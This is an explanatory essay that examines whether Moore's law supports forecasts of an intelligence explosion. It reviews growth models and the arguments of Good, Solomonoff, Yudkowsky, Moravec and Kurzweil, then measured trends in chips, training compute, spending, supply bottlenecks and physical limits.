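# Does Moore's law imply an intelligence explosion? How to judge the step from computing power to machine intelligence

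## The argument from faster computers to an intelligence explosion

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Both ideas date from 1965. Since the 1980s, some computer scientists and futurists have argued that Moore's law will lead to an intelligence explosion. They reason that computing power doubles at regular intervals, so machines will eventually match human researchers. Those machines would then shorten the intervals, and progress would keep accelerating.

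This inference has shaped forecasts for decades. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who introduced the word "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because hardware had improved so steadily. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

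It is also easy to state the inference too loosely to test. "Moore's law" can refer to transistor counts, speed or price, and "explosion" can mean steady doubling or a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Both terms need precise definitions before anyone can judge whether one leads to the other.

### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of its silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes more chips defective. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that this number was 50 and had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was thin, since he had drawn a line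 through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum.

Ten years later, by then at Intel, he took the trend apart. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines. Together these make 640, while the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold. He credited the missing factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. That source was nearly exhausted; he allowed it one more factor of four. So he forecast a slower pace, a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, and this revision is what people now call Moore's law. (The popular figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House, who was estimating the performance of chips.)

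Moore's law is therefore a summary of several engineering trends, each with its own limit, and one of them ended within a decade. Mollick (2006) notes that admirers have called the law "the only stable ruler" for companies in a changing industry, and finds this praise odd given its actual record.

Moore claimed little of what others later inferred from his law. He foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable telephones, and he expected the yearly doubling to last ten years. He made no forecast about machine intelligence. The closest he came to describing a feedback loop was when he suggested in passing that automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering.

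Moore's law is about transistor counts, but writers who argue from it to AI usually need a different quantity, either price-performance (the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys) or compute (the computing power that goes into AI, counted in arithmetic operations). These three quantities can grow at different rates, and growth in transistor counts has slowed since about 2010, so a statement about one is poor evidence about another.

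### Kinds of growth

The other loose end is "explosion". The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after two years.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 0.5 a year | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 5 |
| Exponential | doubles every two years | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 16 |
| Super-exponential, without a singularity | growth rate doubles every two years | 2 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 8 | 32,768 |
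| Singular | each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – |

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. It is singular when the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In the usual model, a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to some power of A, dA/dt = kA^p. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and singular when p is above 1. No value of p produces the growth in the third row, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters have neglected it for that reason. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that growth can overtake every exponential and still be finite on every date.

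Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that whether an exponential accelerates depends on how growth is measured. Absolute growth is the amount added in a given time, so a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage increase, so a step from 1 to 2 equals one from 2 to 4. An exponential speeds up in absolute terms but grows at a constant relative rate. Thorstad also compares how long a thousandfold increase takes under different kinds of growth. It takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. In a singular model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

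Exponential growth alone does not amount to an explosion, as the computer scientist Edward Felten argued in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. By his figures, computing power grew by 60 per cent a year for decades, about ten-billion-fold in all. Its effect on society was still gradual, because people had to find uses for each doubling and those uses brought diminishing returns.

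Felten went further and took exponential growth to be the obvious hypothesis for machine intelligence. He had argued the day before that growth cannot become infinite, but exponential growth does not follow from that. Ruling out infinite growth, the last row of the table, does not rule out the third row, where the quantity grows 32,768-fold in eight years. Growth that fast would feel like an explosion to anyone living through it.

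Fitting a singular curve to past data has its own risk, because the curve can describe past growth well without showing where growth will stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model, which Thorstad mentions, described the growth up to then fairly well but projected that population would reach infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and demographers expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

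### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion and gave the classic argument for it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This core argument depends on the machine's ability to design better machines and has no premise about chips or doubling times.

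The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in steps. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human (AI+), and AI as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse (AI++). Its premises are that, barring disasters or a decision to stop, the first will come, the first will lead to the second, and the second will lead to the third. Good's reasoning supports the last step, but that step also has a gap, because "could design even better machines" doesn't specify how much better. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more capable than its designer, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and the gain keeps halving forever. Every machine is then better than its designer, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the original designer.

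Felten also disputed the word "unquestionably", using chess as his example. Over more than thirty years, the hardware and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose almost linearly. If designing machines follows the same pattern, and the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows over time T as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

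The analogy with chess is weaker than it looks, because a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about the same factor. Whether chess programs improved slowly or quickly depends on which scale more closely resembles skill at designing machines, and we cannot tell which from the chess record. Good still bears the burden of proof, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring a strong return in better design and gave no measurement of that return.

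### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine inference since the 1950s, added a timescale to Good's argument and so linked it to Moore's law. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the cost of computing halves every four years because a community of human computer scientists keeps working on it. If machines reach the ability of one such scientist, and people buy enough of them to match the human community in number, the community doubles and the halving time drops from four years to two. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more machine scientists, which cut the halving time again.

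His equations are short. Let c be the size of the whole community, with the human part counted as 1, let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let R be the yearly spending on machine scientists:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A = (ln 2)/4, so that humans alone produce a doubling every four years

Combining them gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. The square matters most because, once c is large, it grows in proportion to its own square, which is the singular case with p = 2. R = 1 means spending enough in one year, at the starting price, to duplicate the human community. Solomonoff gives the time for c to reach infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore delays that point by less than 17 years.

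He also estimated that hardware equal to a human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985 and that its price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years, so ten thousand such machines would cost a hundred million dollars around 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead forecast that the scientific community would become a hundred times larger.

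Solomonoff acknowledged two weaknesses in his argument. First, computing prices had kept falling only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors, and for technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Second, hardware would not be enough without a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. His equations also rely on the implicit assumption that doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate at which prices fall, however many improvements they have already found.

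Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, boiled the idea down in 1996 in a web article, *Staring at the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Two years after machines reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They now get through two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals form a geometric series:

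2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

In the last row of the table above, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though the researchers experience two years before each one.

In November 1996 Yudkowsky put the argument to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, in a thread titled *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step would take longer, even for smarter beings. Yudkowsky replied that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law" to outpace the difficulty of any task, no matter how it grew.

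His conclusion doesn't follow, because his series assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the intervals become 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on, and they add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every interval lasts two years, as in an ordinary Moore's law. If each takes three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down even though ever faster machines are doing all the work.

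Two replies on the list disputed other parts of the argument. Hanson (1996) answered that "Computer power does not equal smartness" and that nobody had shown why a doubling should take two subjective years. Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling, arguing that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and chip-making would soon reach its optical limits. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky himself marked the article "obsolete" and in later work endorsed neither its estimate of a singularity by 2021 nor the reasoning from hardware trends.

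### How little feedback a singularity needs

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asks how strong the feedback must be for a model to run to infinity. He starts with the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V, and assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). If people alone produce knowledge, at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date. If people and computers both contribute, V also reaches a singularity, but long before then the curve looks just like Moore's law, so we cannot tell from decades of clean exponential data whether the runaway lies ahead.

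He conceded that V = exp(W) is surely too optimistic, since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. He then tried weaker assumptions. The singularity remains if speed grows only with the square of knowledge, but growth is merely exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003) narrowed the gap further in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showing that the model dx/dt = x^p produces a singularity for any p above 1. Bringing p closer to 1 only postpones it. With p = 1.1 and a starting value of 1, x reaches 2.87 after one unit of time, while a plain exponential with the same start reaches 2.72, a difference that few real data sets could distinguish. After five units the values are 1,024 and 148, and at ten units the first is infinite. A narrow range of models lies between these two cases. With dx/dt = x(1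 + log x), x grows as a double exponential but remains finite at all times. If the logarithm is squared, the model again produces a singularity.

It is therefore easy to build a model that ends in infinity. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, raised the natural objection that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people wastes effort. *Re: Hans Moravec*, which quotes him, adds the more serious objection that such modeling is an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

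The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought these ideas to a wide public, argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that each stage of a technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. In his account, when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 machines across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series. He expected Moore's law in the strict sense to end by 2019 and did not think its end would matter.

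That means his argument doesn't depend on Moore's law, but it does depend on the bolder claim that a successor technology will always be ready in time. There were only four transitions between the five technologies, which is a small sample from which to derive a law.

In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil (2005) assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power times the resources people devote to it. He also assumes that these resources grow exponentially, so computing power grows as a double exponential. He estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, and extrapolates that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power around 2023 and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. These are estimates of hardware capacity, and a separate argument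 is needed to show how much thought that hardware could produce.

Kurzweil notes that any power above 1 would produce a singularity. He rejects that possibility because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the historical data fit a double exponential. In the earlier essay he writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The philosopher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), observes that Kurzweil assumes resources grow on a fixed schedule, unaffected by the knowledge they produce. If better technology made the economy even a little richer, and so enlarged the research budget, the same equations would produce a singularity.

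Sandberg, who lists nine meanings of "singularity", remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Ord treats the point where the model reaches infinity as a date by which something outside the model must have taken over. The impossibility of infinity is not enough reason to dismiss the whole argument, because a singular curve may describe real growth well before it fails. The open question is how far growth follows the curve before that happens.

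### Speed and intelligence

A speed explosion is a runaway process in which faster machines design still faster machines in ever less time. Chalmers calls it logically independent of the intelligence explosion, and either can happen without the other. A machine with the talents of an ordinary chip designer could keep doubling its speed until it did centuries of design work in an afternoon, yet never have an idea beyond an ordinary designer. Machines could also each build a more intelligent successor but always take two years to do it, so that intelligence rose without limit while the pace of design stayed the same.

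Chalmers also combines the speed explosion with the intelligence explosion. If each generation takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every limit within four years. After ten generations, a day or two before the four years are up, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent. For nearly the whole period, then, the process is a speed explosion with a modest gain in intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

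In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter sets out to extend this analysis. He separates the two explosions, calls for a more careful account of what intelligence is, and compares what participants in an explosion would experience with what human observers would see from outside. The point of view matters because speed is relative. If a society of researchers existed, with all its laboratories, inside one computer, nobody inside could tell if the computer started running twice as fast. They would make the same discoveries in the same order after the same number of subjective years. An outside observer would see science accelerate, but only as long as the researchers needed nothing from the observer's world, such as a new chip from a factory.

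In a sentence reproduced on organism.earth, Good had already given machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and humans the advantage in imagination. Moore's law bears directly on routine calculation. Anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from it also has to explain how faster calculation would give machines imagination.

### The inference as five premises

The argument from Moore's law to an intelligence explosion needs five premises. Good's version doesn't need the first, because better programs might sustain the improvement on a fixed stock of machines. In the Moore's law version, the basis for the first premise changes when machines take over the research. Until then, the doubling of compute is an extrapolation from what human engineers have achieved. Afterwards, their record is no longer evidence for it, and it has to follow from premises 3 to 5.

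1. Compute keeps doubling. The bottleneck is hardware: the physical limits of chips and the rising price of getting round them. Moore saw one of his own sources of progress dry up in ten years. Leitl announced the end in 1996, too early.

2. More compute gives more capability, meaning what an AI system can do, measured on tasks. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the performance of AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. What threatens the premise is a shortage of ideas or, for machines that learn from examples, of data. Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and extrapolated hardware a poor guide.

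3. Capable machines do the research. Here the danger is the work that stays with people. Solomonoff counted each machine as a complete scientist; a machine that does most of a scientist's job still waits for a human to do the rest.

4. Each improvement costs no more research than the machines can supply. Rising difficulty is the bottleneck, the one Hanson named in 1996. In Yudkowsky's series the runaway disappears as soon as each doubling takes twice the work of the one before.

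5. Nothing else holds the machines up. Researchers need hardware on which to test their ideas, and some steps, such as building a factory or training a large model, take time however fast the researchers think. Ord makes this a condition of singular growth: the generation time, from one system to the improved successor it helped to build, must itself shrink towards zero.

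## Measure how fast computing power is growing

The argument's first premise, that compute keeps doubling, can be true of one quantity and false of another. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, has barely risen since about 2005, but training compute, the number of operations used to make a model, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest AI models. A forecaster has to choose a quantity before looking up its growth rate, and the choice depends on the question. Transistor counts measure the state of chip-making, and price-performance measures how much compute a fixed budget buys. Training compute is relevant to questions about the most capable systems, and the world's stock of AI chips limits how many copies of those systems can run at once.

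### Transistors and clock speed

The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey (2026) concluded in *What's next for computing?* that Moore's law in the strict sense is "definitely slowing". He plotted the average transistor count of each year's processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years. His figures come from a catalogue he built with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who opened it to the public on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

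A cruder check is less decisive. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated regression on Wikipedia's list of microprocessors, gives a doubling time of 2.12 years for 1970 to 2026. The doubling time is 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 in the later half, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). Koomey's data deserve more weight because he averages over each year's processors, while Wikipedia's list mixes very different products under one name. After fifty years of doubling every 2.12 years instead of every two, a chip has three-eighths of the transistors that Moore's law predicts. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said in late 2023 that the industry was doubling closer to every three years, according to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*. That pace gives a tenfold increase in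 a decade, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law.

Clock speed stalled for a different reason, which was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. If engineers multiply a transistor's voltage and every dimension by 0.7, it can switch 1.4 times as often on half the power. It also takes up half the area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. This relation, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, according to New Space Economy (2026), a trade site. Transistors leak current when the voltage gets too low, so engineers could no longer reduce it in step with size. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors and speeding them up by the same factors doubles the heat from each square millimetre.

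Processor speed no longer rises in step with transistor counts. In 2005 the fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. Doubling every two years for twenty years would have multiplied that by 1,024, to nearly 4 trillion, but the fastest desktop chips now run at about 6 billion. According to Money.bg, the newest manufacturing process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced chips, adds only 10 to 15 per cent to speed at the same power.

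This especially weakens the argument for a speed explosion. Yudkowsky's series depends on researchers thinking twice as fast after each doubling, but since 2005 extra transistors have mostly let computers do more work in parallel, which is closer to adding a second researcher than to speeding up the first.

### Rates for AI hardware

AI gained more from parallel chips than most other uses of computers did, because most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a chip can do the parts of that job at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collected the specifications of 102 chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker, designed for data centres between 2006 and 2025, and fitted an exponential to each measure. The other figures below come from *Trends in AI*, *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated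 in November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), all by the research institute Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | 1970–2026 | 1.39× | 2.1 years | The Stochastic Parrot |
| Clock speed | since about 2005 | close to none | – | New Space Economy |
| Operations per second, best Nvidia chip | 2007–2025 | 1.69× | 1.3 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
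| Memory bandwidth, best Nvidia chip | 2007–2025 | 1.30× | 2.7 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Operations per second per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Operations per joule, leading AI chips | recent generations | 1.3–1.4× | 2–2.7 years | Epoch AI |
| AI compute sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| World's stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3× | 8 months | Epoch AI |
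| Compute in the largest training runs | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | Epoch AI |

The best chips outpace Moore's law partly through changes that designers can make only once. Nvidia added circuits that only multiply matrices, and AI developers learned to work with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so moving from 32 bits to 4 raises it about eightfold, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Growth estimates that compare a 16-bit figure for an old chip with a 4-bit figure for a new one are nearly twice as high as those of Del Sozzo and colleagues, who hold the precision at 16 bits. In slides for a 2026 lecture at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy judged that the first decade of such specialised chips is almost over and that its easy gains are "largely harvested".

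The chips also became more expensive. The launch price of Nvidia's best model rose by 22.7 per cent a year, so its 68.7 per cent annual gain in speed shrinks to about 37 per cent per dollar. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, rose by only 5.6 per cent a year per dollar. A chip can't run at full speed while it waits for data, so the gain in speed overstates progress on tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

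The figure of 49 per cent for annual growth in price-performance needs similar care. Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. It grew by about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then by about 100 per cent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one big switch in them are a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 32 per cent a year, and this slower rate is the safer default. Over a decade, it multiplies what a dollar buys by 16, compared with 54 at the faster rate.

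Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for the growth of energy efficiency. One is roughly 40 per cent a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29 per cent a year. Its own example is closer to the lower figure, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a growth rate of 32 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 55 per cent a year for 16-bit arithmetic on the best chips, over a longer period that includes the one-off gains.

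All these rates are based on specifications, and the work computers actually do can grow faster or slower. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Chips, money and time in training compute

Training compute is the product of three factors: how fast each chip works, how many chips the developer uses and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of them for the largest models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold:

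1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65-fold a year

A direct fit to training compute over the same period gives 4.17, a little higher than the product of the three factors, 3.65, because Epoch AI is missing one or more of the three figures for some models. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product. Faster chips account for 27 per cent (ln 1.41 / ln 3.65), more chips for about 40 per cent and longer runs for 33 per cent.

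The number of chips doesn't quite measure spending, because each new chip costs more than the last. A second calculation uses costs directly. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. Dividing the first by the second shows that compute per dollar has grown 1.43-fold a year, close to the measured growth in price-performance. In logarithms, spending explains 78 per cent of the growth in training compute and cheaper computing 22 per cent. Spending here includes longer training runs, because using a chip for an extra month costs more. By either method, about three-quarters of the growth came from spending more money and training for longer.

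The computing power used in recent training runs is hard to measure because developers seldom publish the details. For 2022 to 2024 alone, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports a 90 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold growth a year. The long-run trend is much more certain than any estimate for the past two years.

The decomposition also gives the growth that would remain if one source dried up:

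| What stops | Remaining growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65× | 1.8 years |
| Chips stop getting faster | 2.59× | 2.4 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.38× | 2.7 years |
| Developers stop adding chips | 2.16× | 3.0 years |
| Runs and chip numbers both level off | 1.41× | 6.7 years |

If chips stopped improving, training compute could still grow 2.6-fold a year for as long as investors paid for it. If spending stopped growing but Moore's law held, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. So the end of Moore's law would not by itself refute a forecast of rapid growth in AI, nor would its continuation support one.

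Longer training runs, one of the three sources of growth, are already close to their limit. A developer who starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available at the time, while a rival who starts later can use better ones and overtake. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that on current trends the largest will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. To stay on trend after that, developers would have to increase their number of chips by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 1.7.

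Leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute rose about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Developers cannot keep increasing their share for long. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two hold 20 per cent of the stock and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, they will double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

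### How long the spending can grow

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a trillion dollars in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have raised their investment by about 70 per cent a year. If AI spending kept growing at that rate, it would equal world output in about nine years. Its growth has to slow well before then, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. A forecast that relies on AI speeding up the economy assumes part of its conclusion.

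Growth in sales of AI compute has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the 2023 rate, sales would have risen 36-fold over the next two years, but they rose only about sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and suggests that buyers may be between two generations of chips. Finance is also tighter. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected, on its *AI data centers* page, that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year, after which they would have to borrow, raise capital or draw on reserves.

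Computing power can keep growing even when spending on it doesn't. Suppose companies had frozen their spending at its 2025 level. The world's stock of computing power tripled that year to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so they bought about 13 million. With price-performance rising 49 per cent a year, the same money buys 20 million in 2026, 30 million in 2027 and 44 million in 2028. If no chips are retired, the stock doubles in the first year, grows by 74 per cent in the second and 64 per cent in the third, and its growth then slows towards 49 per cent a year.

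### Memory, factories and electricity

Spending more money doesn't always produce more AI chips immediately, because each chip needs several scarce inputs and the scarcest one limits production. A factory prints the logic circuits on a silicon wafer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic.

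Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck in 2025. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

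The supply of advanced logic chips is likely to tighten next, as Nvidia moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. AI companies can get more of these chips by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but only up to a limit. Going from 12 per cent of the world's output to all of it would multiply their supply by about eight, enough for little more than two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

Growth in advanced packaging capacity is slowing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip data puts TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected at the end of 2026. Using the middle of each range, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and is expected to grow 1.4-fold in 2026. Better chips get more computing out of each wafer, so computing power can grow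 faster than packaging capacity, but only to a limited extent.

Electricity demand grows roughly in proportion to spending on AI chips, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. A dollar's worth of chips therefore draws about as much power as it did years ago, even though the chips are more efficient. AI data centres already have a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Companies are adding computing capacity faster than the grid can supply power, according to a news summary, *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026).

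### Distance to the physical limits

None of these bottlenecks is a law of physics. The physicist Rolf Landauer found one that is in 1961: erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Cook (2026), in *All you need is Tofolli gates*, gives the bound as

E ≥ kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use less than a million times the minimum, by the figures in the *MIT Technology Review* summary. A factor of a million is 20 doublings. If energy efficiency doubles every 2 to 2.7 years, chips would reach the bound in 40 to 54 years at most.

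That bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer could avoid it by not erasing any. Works in Progress gives the example of an ordinary computer adding 3 and 5, which keeps the 8 and erases the record of which numbers it added. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, showed that a computer could instead keep enough of that record to run the calculation backwards after copying out the answer, recovering the energy rather than releasing it as heat. This method, called reversible computing, is possible in theory, but no commercial AI chip uses it.

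The limit on speed is far more remote. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass were converted to energy and used to compute. That is roughly 35 orders of magnitude, or 116 doublings, above current technology. His "ultimate laptop" would be at a billion degrees, so it isn't a practical design.

Physics therefore doesn't rule out decades of further growth, but engineers still have to find ways to achieve it. Transistors will hit practical limits long before they reach Lloyd's limits. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası* reports on a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec, which projects new transistor generations until 2046, but at intervals of two to four years from 2034 on. Chip makers are also starting to stack circuits in layers. Shivam's *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers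 look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing* reports that researchers at the University of Illinois stacked three layers by processing very thin silicon below 200 °C, cool enough to avoid damaging the layers underneath. Stacking adds transistors without shrinking them, but the heat from the inner layers still has to escape.

### AI that designs chips

The original argument also requires machines to speed up the improvement of hardware, not merely benefit from it. AI systems have helped design chips since about 2020, but the gains Google has measured are small.

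Google's AlphaChip system does floorplanning, which means arranging the large blocks of a circuit so that the wires between them stay short. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the system places one block after another and gets a score for the finished layout. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips, and in 2024 reported wires about 6 per cent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Other researchers, among them Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods and commercial software did as well or better. Google replied that these researchers had skipped the system's preliminary training and given it too little compute. Even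 on Google's account, AlphaChip shortens only one stage of chip design and slightly improves the result.

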